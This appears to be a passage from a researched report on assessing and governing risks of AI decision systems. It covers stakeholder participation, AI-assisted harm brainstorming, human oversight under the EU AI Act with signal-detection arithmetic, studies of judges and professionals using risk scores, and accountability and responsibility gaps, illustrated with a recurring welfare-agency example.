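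Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the workshop about a New York City law that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. When campaigners asked why the law did not cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Givens suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups. Holstein recommended defining success and how to measure it before development starts, together with people who know the field.

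There are practical objections to this. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University told the workshop that complex assessments can be very expensive. Bogen noted that it is difficult to fit measures to each setting while keeping them consistent enough to compare organisations. Holstein accepted that a local observation may not hold more widely, and wanted researchers to test these observations with quantitative data and then go back to the people who made them.

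Involving tenants early can still be a formality if the agency records their preferred measure but uses its own. HUDERIA's criteria for engagement include publishing the findings and making named people or departments responsible for following up the measures against harm, but both are only advice. The agency could answer its critics more convincingly by publishing every suggestion with the change it led to or the reason for rejecting it.

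### AI in a team's brainstorming

Because participation is slow and expensive, some researchers have tried using AI to help teams think of harms. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) designed such a tool in five workshops with 28 people. Participants imagined they were developing a chatbot companion for emotional support. They listed its possible effects, grouped them and proposed measures against the risks.

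Early participants liked the idea of an AI team member that made suggestions. The researchers built one that posted suggestions every five to seven minutes, but the next participants found it intrusive and patronising. In the final version, the AI gave hints when the team asked for them, grouped similar ideas and looked up real incidents.

The researchers then tested this version with 54 people in ten further workshops. Some teams used a structured method, such as tracing chains of consequences or imagining what a particular stakeholder sees and feels, and others started with a blank page. Half the teams had the AI tool. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering and had not taken part in the workshops scored each benefit, risk and countermeasure.

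For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more items, and their risks scored higher for plausibility (3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56) and severity (3.56, compared with 3.30). Other teams assessed a system that helps allocate donated kidneys, and for them AI made little difference to quality. The paper reports 22% more items with AI for this system, but the counts in its results table add up to 41% more.

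The study held ten workshops, with only one team for each combination of system, method and AI use, so one talkative or well-informed team could have produced much of any difference between combinations. The tool also ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed, so the kidney result is poor evidence of what AI can now do in specialised fields.

Govers and colleagues noticed that people thought of more systemic and longer-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested faults in the model's capabilities. For the welfare software, the AI might list inaccurate scores, whereas a person might worry that families will stop applying for support. Participants generally wanted to think of their own ideas first and leave tedious work such as sorting to the AI. One participant admitted that teams short of time became "less critical of what the tool said".

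People who had used the AI on the chatbot also felt more confident about assessing risks (3.80 out of 5, compared with 3.03) and more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 compared with 1.97). These feelings may have been justified, but nobody tested whether the participants had found the risks that mattered. The participants came from universities and companies, and all had at least a bachelor's degree. Their teams could only guess how a lonely user or a patient might feel.

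### Searching past incidents for similar failures

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that recommends past AI incidents relevant to a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. A language model labels the product and each incident on eight dimensions, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. A ranking model then compares these labels and the wording of the descriptions, and selects the most relevant incidents, five by default. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product and suggests measures against it. Users can correct the tool's labels and its ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

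Twenty-one people familiar with AI used the tool to assess a product, and their comments led the researchers to add 13 dimensions, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards, applicable laws and how a failure happens. The original dimensions covered a product's users but not other people it might affect. For the welfare software, the first version would therefore have recorded the investigators but not the applicants.

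To test RiskLens's recommendations, the researchers had a language model compare them with those from a generic alternative. The model picked the original version's recommendations in 86.2% of comparisons and the expanded version's in 91.4%. These figures don't show how much the new dimensions helped, because the researchers also changed the judging criteria to reflect the users' comments, so the second test rewarded what they had just added. They checked a sample of the first set of judgments against people's opinions.

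RiskLens also depends on what people report. If nobody records the evictions that follow suspended payments, the tool has no such incident to recommend. The suggestions for new dimensions show that users can improve such a tool, but they came from people familiar with AI, so they don't show what someone whose payments had stopped would have added.

### When a model stands in for people

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) use language models to simulate stakeholders. They asked GPT-4o to list up to nine kinds of stakeholder for each of three systems: a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle and a bank's fraud detector. They put each stakeholder into a short description, such as surgeons using the medical assistant, and reworded each description in six ways. Another tool based on a language model then selected risks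 for each version from a list compiled by IBM.

A risk counted for a stakeholder only if it appeared for every wording that had produced any risks. The researchers called it a conflict when stakeholders differed on whether something was a risk, and they found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant. The system also generates rules to explain each judgment, so a user can see, for example, that one simulated stakeholder finds human review reassuring and another doesn't.

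These conflicts may have little to do with real disagreements. For example, if the model lists biased data as a risk for surgeons in five of the six wordings and for patients in all six, the method records a conflict between them, even though a small change of wording caused it. The method also records a conflict when only one stakeholder differs from the others, so the figure for fraud detection does not mean that stakeholders disagree two-thirds of the time. And the model is given no information about the patients beyond the few words that name them. The experiments compare simulated stakeholders with one another, not with actual surgeons or patients.

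A simulation could still be useful, because a development team that has never thought about patients' families may do so after seeing them on a list. Only 11% of the people Kallina and colleagues surveyed had involved affected people who don't use the system, so in many cases there would be no conversation with such people for the simulation to replace.

A model that simulates stakeholders can't report information it has no access to, such as a large local employer's recent change to its payslips. It may also give a single "patient" view where real patients disagree. If the same model chooses the stakeholders and simulates their views, any group it leaves out will be missing from the whole assessment. Simulated applicants also can't refuse to cooperate, organise a campaign or hold the agency to a promise, and even a perfect prediction of their answers would not give the real applicants a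 say.

Researchers could measure part of this loss by asking real applicants, simulated applicants and the development team to separately list and rate the harms of the same system. Raters who did not know where each list came from could then count the harms that only one group had found, and later check which of those harms occurred. The system should be local and have little written about it, so that the model simulating the applicants can't repeat published criticism. The researchers should also compare how much real and simulated applicants disagree among themselves, because simulated ratings could be accurate on average and still miss the people who would suffer most.

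None of the three AI studies made this comparison. Future studies could also track whether organisations talk to more or fewer affected people after adopting such a tool.

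## Human oversight of AI decisions

Once the welfare software is scoring files, the agency relies on human oversight to catch the software's mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an investigator who signs every file but never notices a mistake isn't an effective overseer. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre.

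### In, on and over the loop

A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and can step in, and a human over the loop sets the limits and reviews the overall results. Kandikatla and Radeljić's "human in command" is much like this last role.

The three forms differ most when the person does nothing. If an investigator in the loop never opens a file, the investigation doesn't start and the family keeps its support. If a supervisor on the loop misses a mistake, the family's payment stops. If a director over the loop looks at the figures once a quarter, a fault can continue for three months. But an investigator in the loop offers little protection if they click "confirm" without reading the file, because the software has then made the decision.

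Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers according to what the overseer can change. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, systemic oversight reviews results over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An investigator who suspects a pattern across many files needs a way to report it to someone who can check it and have the model changed.

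### What the AI Act requires

According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Deployers' duties include choosing and supporting the overseers, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

| Who or what | Article | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| System | 14 | Has tools for effective oversight and safeguards that suit its risks, its autonomy and the setting |
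| Overseer | 14 | Is able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely |
| Deployer | 26 | Follows the instructions for use, assigns overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitors the system, and keeps its logs for at least six months |

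The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the welfare software could open an investigation only after someone enters a reason, or the provider could tell the agency to have a second person review certain files. If the agency has reason to think the software creates a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use of the software.

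Article 14 requires a second human check only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other high-risk systems, neither article expressly requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop may be enough where the risks allow it. The articles also don't specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

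Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a provider from these duties, which start in December 2027 for systems like the welfare software. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It is the only psychological bias the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names one. They argue that the Act places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to stay aware of the bias, but its causes also include individual, motivational and organisational factors. For example,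 a provider can display a warning, but the agency using the system decides how many files an investigator must clear each day.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the system, a regulator would often have to know the right decision, and many decisions have no undisputed right answer. They recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

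### Oversight as error detection

An overseer can fail by letting a wrong decision stand or by overriding a correct one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, measures both kinds of failure. The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong decisions that the overseer corrects. The false override rate, F, is the share of its correct decisions that the overseer wrongly changes. Together they give the overseer's sensitivity, d′, the ability to tell wrong decisions from correct ones:

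d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who overrides decisions at random has equal H and F, so their d′ is 0.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A human overseer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions, which gives a respectable d′ of about 2.2. The overseer corrects 14 errors and misses 6, but also reverses 49 of the 980 correct decisions. This leaves 6 + 49 = 55 errors, compared with 20 if nobody had checked.

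The break-even point follows from counting errors with and without the overseer. If the system makes N decisions and its error rate is e, it makes N × e errors by itself. With the overseer, the errors left are the missed ones, N × e × (1 − H), plus the new ones, N × (1 − e) × F. The overseer reduces the total only if the new errors are fewer than the corrected ones, so that (1 − e) × F < e × H. Dividing by (1 − e) gives the condition:

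F < H × e/(1 − e)

In the example, H is 0.7 and e is 0.02, so F has to be below about 1.4%, which means the overseer must wrongly override fewer than 14 of the 980 correct decisions. The table shows how the result changes with the overseer's behaviour and the quality of the system.

| System's errors in 1,000 decisions | H | F | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
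| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 70% | 5% | 14 | 49 | 55 |
| 20 | 70% | 1% | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| 20 | 24% | 0.2% | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| 200 | 70% | 5% | 140 | 40 | 100 |

The same overseer halves the errors of a bad system but nearly triples those of a good one. As a system improves, overseers need to be more careful about overriding it, or they will cause more errors than they prevent.

An overseer can reduce F by demanding more evidence before intervening, but this also reduces H. With a d′ of 2.2 and 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, the best threshold gives an H of about 24% and an F of about 0.2%. That leaves 17 errors, only three fewer than with no overseer. A substantial improvement requires a higher d′, and therefore an overseer with better information, more skill or more time. A warning about automation bias might make overseers more suspicious of all the system's output, which would raise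 both H and F without making overseers better at distinguishing correct decisions from errors.

These totals treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose an uncorrected wrong decision does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, for example because the overseer's decisions are easy to appeal. The break-even point then rises tenfold, to about 14%. The overseer who left 55 errors would reduce total harm from 200 units to 109 (6 × 10 + 49), even though the number of errors rises. The agency therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can know whether its overseers help.

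### Measuring an overseer

The number of decisions an overseer changes is a misleading measure of diligence. In the first example, the overseer changes 63 decisions in 1,000, but only 14 of those changes are right. Counting only the errors caught is also misleading, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends scoring false alarms too, by placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. For the welfare investigators, the equivalent would be unusual files that the software has scored correctly.

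Small tests can give extreme results. If an investigator catches all five planted errors, H is 100% and d′ would be infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the number planted, so H becomes 5.5/6, or about 92%. The paper also recommends estimating sensitivity across several tests. A correct rejection can also be lucky, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) separately counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer also names what was wrong. Its overseers were language models, but an agency could apply the same measure to people.

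H and F are harder to measure in real work, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the truth. The welfare agency finds out whether an applicant misreported income only if it investigates. If an investigator drops a file that the software ranked highly, nobody learns whether that was a correction or a mistake. The agency could find out by investigating a small random sample of dropped files, but that would mean investigating more people whom its own staff considered innocent.

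### Professionals choosing with fair and biased AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while combinations did comparatively well in creative tasks such as writing. Combinations tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better, roughly as the break-even condition would predict.

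The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they used old systems. The meta-analysis also set a demanding standard. An overseer may be worth having even without beating the AI's average accuracy, if the errors they catch are much worse than the ones they add.

Later research has looked more closely at professionals and the kinds of errors they correct. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people who hire or lend for a living would correct a discriminatory system in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a small loan that tripled in value and chose how much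 to pay back.

The researchers then trained "fair" and "generic" AI models to predict who would do well. The fair models used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic AI. The screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

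The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and German applicants. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, even though they could see that gender and nationality had affected the grades.

When the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, professionals still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and on average they earned no more with it than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The generic AI nevertheless changed which groups they favoured, so an overseer can distrust a system and still pass on some of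 its bias.

Professionals' own preferences affected their choices to about the same degree in all three groups. This is mildly reassuring, because some researchers had feared that people would use a neutral AI's grades as a baseline for discriminating more precisely. However, the AI, fair or not, did not reduce the influence of those preferences.

In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. In a summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

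The experiment probably exaggerates how badly a well-run oversight system would do, because the professionals had no training with the AI, no feedback and little to lose. They also chose between applicants themselves rather than reviewing decisions the AI had already made. The AI may have looked better than it was, since the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

### Judges and risk scores

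Judges in the United States have used risk scores for years to help decide whether to release people before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the evidence, including the first randomised field trial of such scores. Researchers gave judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, in some of 1,891 cases and withheld it in the others. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But they made both kinds of error, releasing people who went on to reoffend and restricting people who would not have, at rates that did not differ significantly from those of judges without the score.

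The 70% figure doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges would have reached many of the same decisions anyway. The null result might also be due to the score as much as to the judges, since advice that is no better than a judge's own opinion can't help much, however well the judge uses it. One analysis compared the PSA with judges deciding alone and found that following the PSA would have wrongly imposed cash bail more often.

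Algorithmic advice also has modest effects in laboratory studies, which mostly use members of the public instead of judges. In one study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases. In another, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced risk scores, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

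Judges may rely less on risk scores as time passes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a study by Stevenson and Doleac of Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. They found that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The public safety gains that the designers had expected did not appear.

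Judges may have been justified in some of their departures from the scores. Age predicts reoffending, but a judge may also consider a young person less blameworthy and depart from the score for that reason, without disputing the prediction. Other departures are more troubling, because departing from the score's advice correlated with longer sentences for black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider judges' bias a possible explanation.

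Overseers also differ greatly. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, though this is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the more successful judges chose relevant information. With so few judges, this finding is only suggestive, but the welfare agency could study the reasons its best investigators give for overriding the software and teach them to the others.

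Like the welfare agency, researchers can't see what would have happened under a different decision. They can see whether a released defendant reoffends, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Random assignment helps because it makes the cases with and without a score comparable. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on a related trial that also assigned PSA recommendations at random. The researchers have all the information judges had when they decided, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a judge's decision from the reasons for it.

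Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on algorithms. Their conclusion may not apply to the welfare investigators. Judges are senior, independent and used to defending their decisions, whereas an investigator may have a daily target and a manager who asks about every override.

Another way to use imperfect human and AI judgments is to collect them independently and then combine them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this is more accurate than having the AI advise the person. For example, an investigator could rate a file before seeing the software's score, and the agency could then combine the two ratings by a fixed rule. The score could not sway the investigator's rating, but the rule would determine the decision, so somebody would still need the power to override it.

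### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they may do more harm than good. He cited evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, such as noticing a system's errors and correcting for its biases. Requiring oversight therefore gives a false sense of security. It also legitimises flawed systems, because an agency that couldn't justify letting an algorithm make a decision alone can still adopt it by promising that a person will check it. If harm follows, that person may be blamed.

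Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it. Green calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to oversight by individual reviewers.

The later experiments support Green's conclusion better than they support the fear of automation bias. Neither the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study nor the judges in the trial followed the AI blindly, but the professionals failed to prevent discrimination, and the judges made about as many errors with the score as without it. An agency that cites a human reviewer as its safeguard should therefore have to show what that reviewer achieves.

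The AI Act avoids part of the problem. Article 14 aims oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a reviewer isn't supposed to make up for poor data or an unfair model. The Commission also holds that human involvement does not change a system's risk class, so a provider can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. But Green wants something close to a requirement that providers test overseers on known errors and publish the results, and Article 14 has no such requirement.

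### Training, time, authority and the design of the work

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can easily fail and that poor design can create an illusion of control, so they set out what an overseer needs. To monitor a system, the overseer must have the relevant information and be able to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that would help in time must be available. The investigators lack relevant information if the screen doesn't show which facts raised a score, and they can't intervene in time if the software suspends payments before they see the file.

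The framework includes a template on which an organisation records who watches what, how often, and when they should intervene. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise showed that each of two official overseers might leave a problem to the other. These were desk exercises, so they show that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether overseers catch more errors under a better plan.

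In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had graded university exams. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that an AI had already graded, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves, then realised they couldn't finish. They described the work as frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. They then considered more selective strategies, such as checking answers with no points or full points, or students who had narrowly failed. They also considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which may help an overseer stay alert but is a poor way to find errors.

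Feelings about the consequences also influenced which errors participants wanted to correct. One participant looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and found this more satisfying. An overseer who corrects errors in only one direction changes the overall results, even if every correction is right. The welfare agency might welcome this effect if investigators mostly spare innocent families, but it should be aware of it.

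Participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, to do something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues. In the second session, they designed screens to meet these needs. Some removed the "accept" button for each answer because it encouraged them to regrade everything, leaving only a button for changing a grade. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence so they could start with the ones "where they need me most".

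Sorting can reduce errors as well as save time. Suppose that the 100 decisions in which the system is least confident include 12 of its 20 errors. An overseer who checks only these, again with an H of 70% and an F of 5%, corrects about 8 errors and adds about 4. This leaves about 16 errors in total, including the 8 among the unchecked decisions, compared with 55 when the same person checks all 1,000. The result improves because errors are six times as common among the decisions checked, which raises the break-even value of F from 1.4% to about 9.5%.

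This works only if the system gives its wrong decisions lower confidence scores. The welfare software might assign high confidence to wrong decisions about people with several jobs, and sorting by confidence would then hide the files that need a check. Also checking a random sample of the high-confidence decisions would help reveal these errors.

Faas and colleagues turned the results into 12 points for designers to consider, using research on what makes work motivating. They did not measure how many grading errors participants caught before or after redesigning the screens. Nine of the 12 participants' experience may also be hard to generalise — 

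they worked in groups made up entirely of students — and the participants had little or no experience of grading with AI. The reply to Green is therefore plausible but largely untested. A direct test would randomly give some investigators more time, feedback and authority, then compare their H and F with those of colleagues under the old conditions.

### Approving hundreds of actions a day

High volume is a particular problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and may ask a person to approve each one. If an agent asks for 500 approvals a day, a user who spends ten seconds on each needs 83 minutes a day. If one of the 500 actions is harmful and H is 70%, the user reduces the number of errors only by blocking less than 0.14% of the harmless actions, or less than one a day.

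Counting errors is probably the wrong measure, because blocking a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving a harmful one could delete a customer database. If the second error is 100 times as bad as the first, the break-even value of F rises to about 14%, which an attentive person could easily meet. It is harder to keep H at 70% after hundreds of harmless requests, and the graders in the workshops struggled after 20 minutes. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting output quickly.

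If AI agents needed approval only for actions that are hard to undo, reviewers would have fewer requests and more time for each. This would not catch harm that builds up from many small, reversible steps, and Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. In such cases, someone would have to review the logs for patterns and have the power to restrict what the agents may do.

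An overseer who is unsure needs an alternative to approving or blocking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts holding or cancelling something that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with the person whose decision it is. An approval screen could include a button that refers the matter to that person, if the organisation has recorded who they are.

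## Who answers for a risk

The practitioners in Munich complained that their tools left accountability unclear. Listing names in the risk register would help, because an investigator would know whom to call about a problem. But a named person is accountable only if somebody else can demand an explanation and act on it.

### An actor and a forum

AI researchers most often use the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office.

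Some scholars think accountability only requires the actor to report, justify itself and debate with the forum. Bovens also includes consequences in the definition, because an actor who can't face any is merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office may expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

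Under this definition, publishing a model card is not accountability, because no one in particular has to read it and judge the company. Participation is also different from accountability, because it usually comes before a decision, while an actor gives account afterwards. Tenants' groups that advise the welfare agency on risks are participants, but they would also be a forum if they could call in the director a year later, ask why the software was still treating people with several jobs differently, and block the contract's renewal.

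In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, meaning a good quality in an organisation or official. A company that calls itself accountable may be claiming the virtue without having the mechanism.

In *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, Wieringa (2020) used Bovens's definition of accountability to organise research on algorithms, including 93 core articles. The review covers five elements: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. Wieringa's own definition, quoted in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021), allows for many actors and forums over a system's life. Some forums may examine only one part of the system, and others all of it.

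The table applies the five elements to the irregular-income risk in the welfare example.

| Element | With only a name in the risk register | With a working forum |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The provider's product manager, who owns the risk | The product manager and the agency's director |
| Forum | Nobody | The city council's audit committee |
| Relationship | The manager has no duty to report | Both must report every quarter and answer questions |
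| Content and criteria | A limit of 1.5, which the provider and agency can change | The two rates, the complaints, and a limit that only the committee can change |
| Consequences | None | The committee can suspend the software or withhold payment |

Suppose the ratio rises to 2.1 after the delivery company opens in the city. The manager writes "monitoring" in the register and does nothing else. The risk has an owner, but nobody asks the manager why the software is still running, so the manager is not accountable in Bovens's sense. The manager's boss could act as a forum, but may care more about keeping the agency as a customer.

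Other forums exist, but many would consider only part of the problem. A tribunal can restore an applicant's payments on appeal, but it will normally look at her case and not at the ratio. A court can sometimes go further. From 2015, Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI to look for possible benefit fraud in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020, after about five years of use, a court overturned the legislation behind it, largely because the system was not transparent enough.

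A forum may not need to understand the algorithm. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that the debate about algorithmic accountability focuses too much on algorithms and their opacity. The audit committee could ask useful questions about a ratio of 2.1 even if no one could explain any individual score.

### When everyone can point to someone else

Suppose the agency had launched the software unchanged, and a family had lost its home after five weeks without support. The provider chose to score income variation, the agency chose to suspend payments, and an investigator confirmed the case. Each could truthfully say the family would have kept its home if one of the others had acted differently.

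Andreas Matthias described a deeper version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control. A machine that learns as it operates may behave in ways its maker couldn't predict and its user can't control, so blaming either would be unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

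Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that there are several gaps, and that organisations and laws cause them as well as learning machines. In the welfare example, the four gaps might look like this:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the eviction, because nobody intended it or was careless.
- **Moral accountability:** the investigator can't explain to the family why she opened their file.
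- **Public accountability:** the director can't explain to the council how the agency chooses whom to investigate.
- **Active responsibility:** the developers never thought that preventing evictions was part of their job.

A common reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each case. In the trial, 1,400 of the 2,000 investigations found nothing. An executive who launched the software after seeing that result could not know which households would be harmed, but could know that about 1,400 a year would lose five weeks of support for no reason. Risk management therefore narrows the culpability gap, because people who have read the assessment can no longer say they did not know, though this may also give executives a reason not to commission one.

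Another reply is that the law can make a company pay without proof that anyone was at fault, as it often does for defective products. This would compensate the family, but it wouldn't give them an explanation, and a rich company might treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Accountability in Bovens's sense partly addresses these problems. The audit committee can ask the director why she launched the software and what she did after the first complaints, even if nobody deserves blame for a particular score.

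Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that any single legal or technical fix can close all four gaps. They recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control", meaning that the system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person involved should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The aim is sensible, but it doesn't specify who that person should be, and an organisation may be tempted to choose somebody junior.

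### The person nearest the machine

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over a system can end up taking the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, although the control room had displayed misleading information about a valve that was stuck open.

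A more recent case is harder to judge. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while driving itself. The safety driver was distracted, and the car maker's emergency braking was off because it interfered with the self-driving software. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* compares three causal models of the crash. In the first the driver can steer the car directly, in the second only through the software, and in the third not at all. The driver can be accountable in the first model but not in the third, so people have to agree on a model before they can agree on who should answer for the death.

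Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but they did not charge Uber. The driver had a brake and was not watching the road, so some of the blame seems fair. But the driver did not switch off the emergency braking or decide that one person should watch a mostly reliable car for hours.

The welfare agency could make a similar mistake by disciplining the investigator who clicked "confirm". Ben Green warned that oversight policies invite this. The agency should first check whether she had the information, time and authority to stop the case. But it can't excuse every overseer, because someone who can always blame the software has less reason to read the file. It would be fairer to ask the investigator what she did in the time she had, and her manager about the daily target.

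Under Barrett and colleagues' rule, each organisation should take responsibility for a risk management task if it has enough information and capability to act, could develop them, or has substantially more of them than others in the supply chain. The provider has the training data, so it should answer for the use of income variation, while the agency should answer for its decisions about when to suspend payments. The rule is for developers of general-purpose models, but it fits here too. One weakness is that a company can avoid responsibility by not collecting the information, which is why the rule also covers capabilities that a company could develop.

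Software agents make it more important to settle these questions in advance. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that a colleague who approves a change can later answer questions, testify and face sanctions. When an AI agent approves it, no one is responsible unless the organisation has already decided who will be. A person may request a change to a program, but then a model writes the code, another tool edits it and an automated pipeline tests and installs it. If the agency let an agent approve updates to its scoring software, the approver listed in the log would be unable to answer to the council.

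### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts agree fairly well about who should deal with the largest AI risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they were to it and how responsible they were for addressing it. Each expert rated only the kinds of risk they knew about. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings.

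Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for most risks. People who are affected by AI systems but don't necessarily use them scored 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly all risks. One expert wrote that these people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

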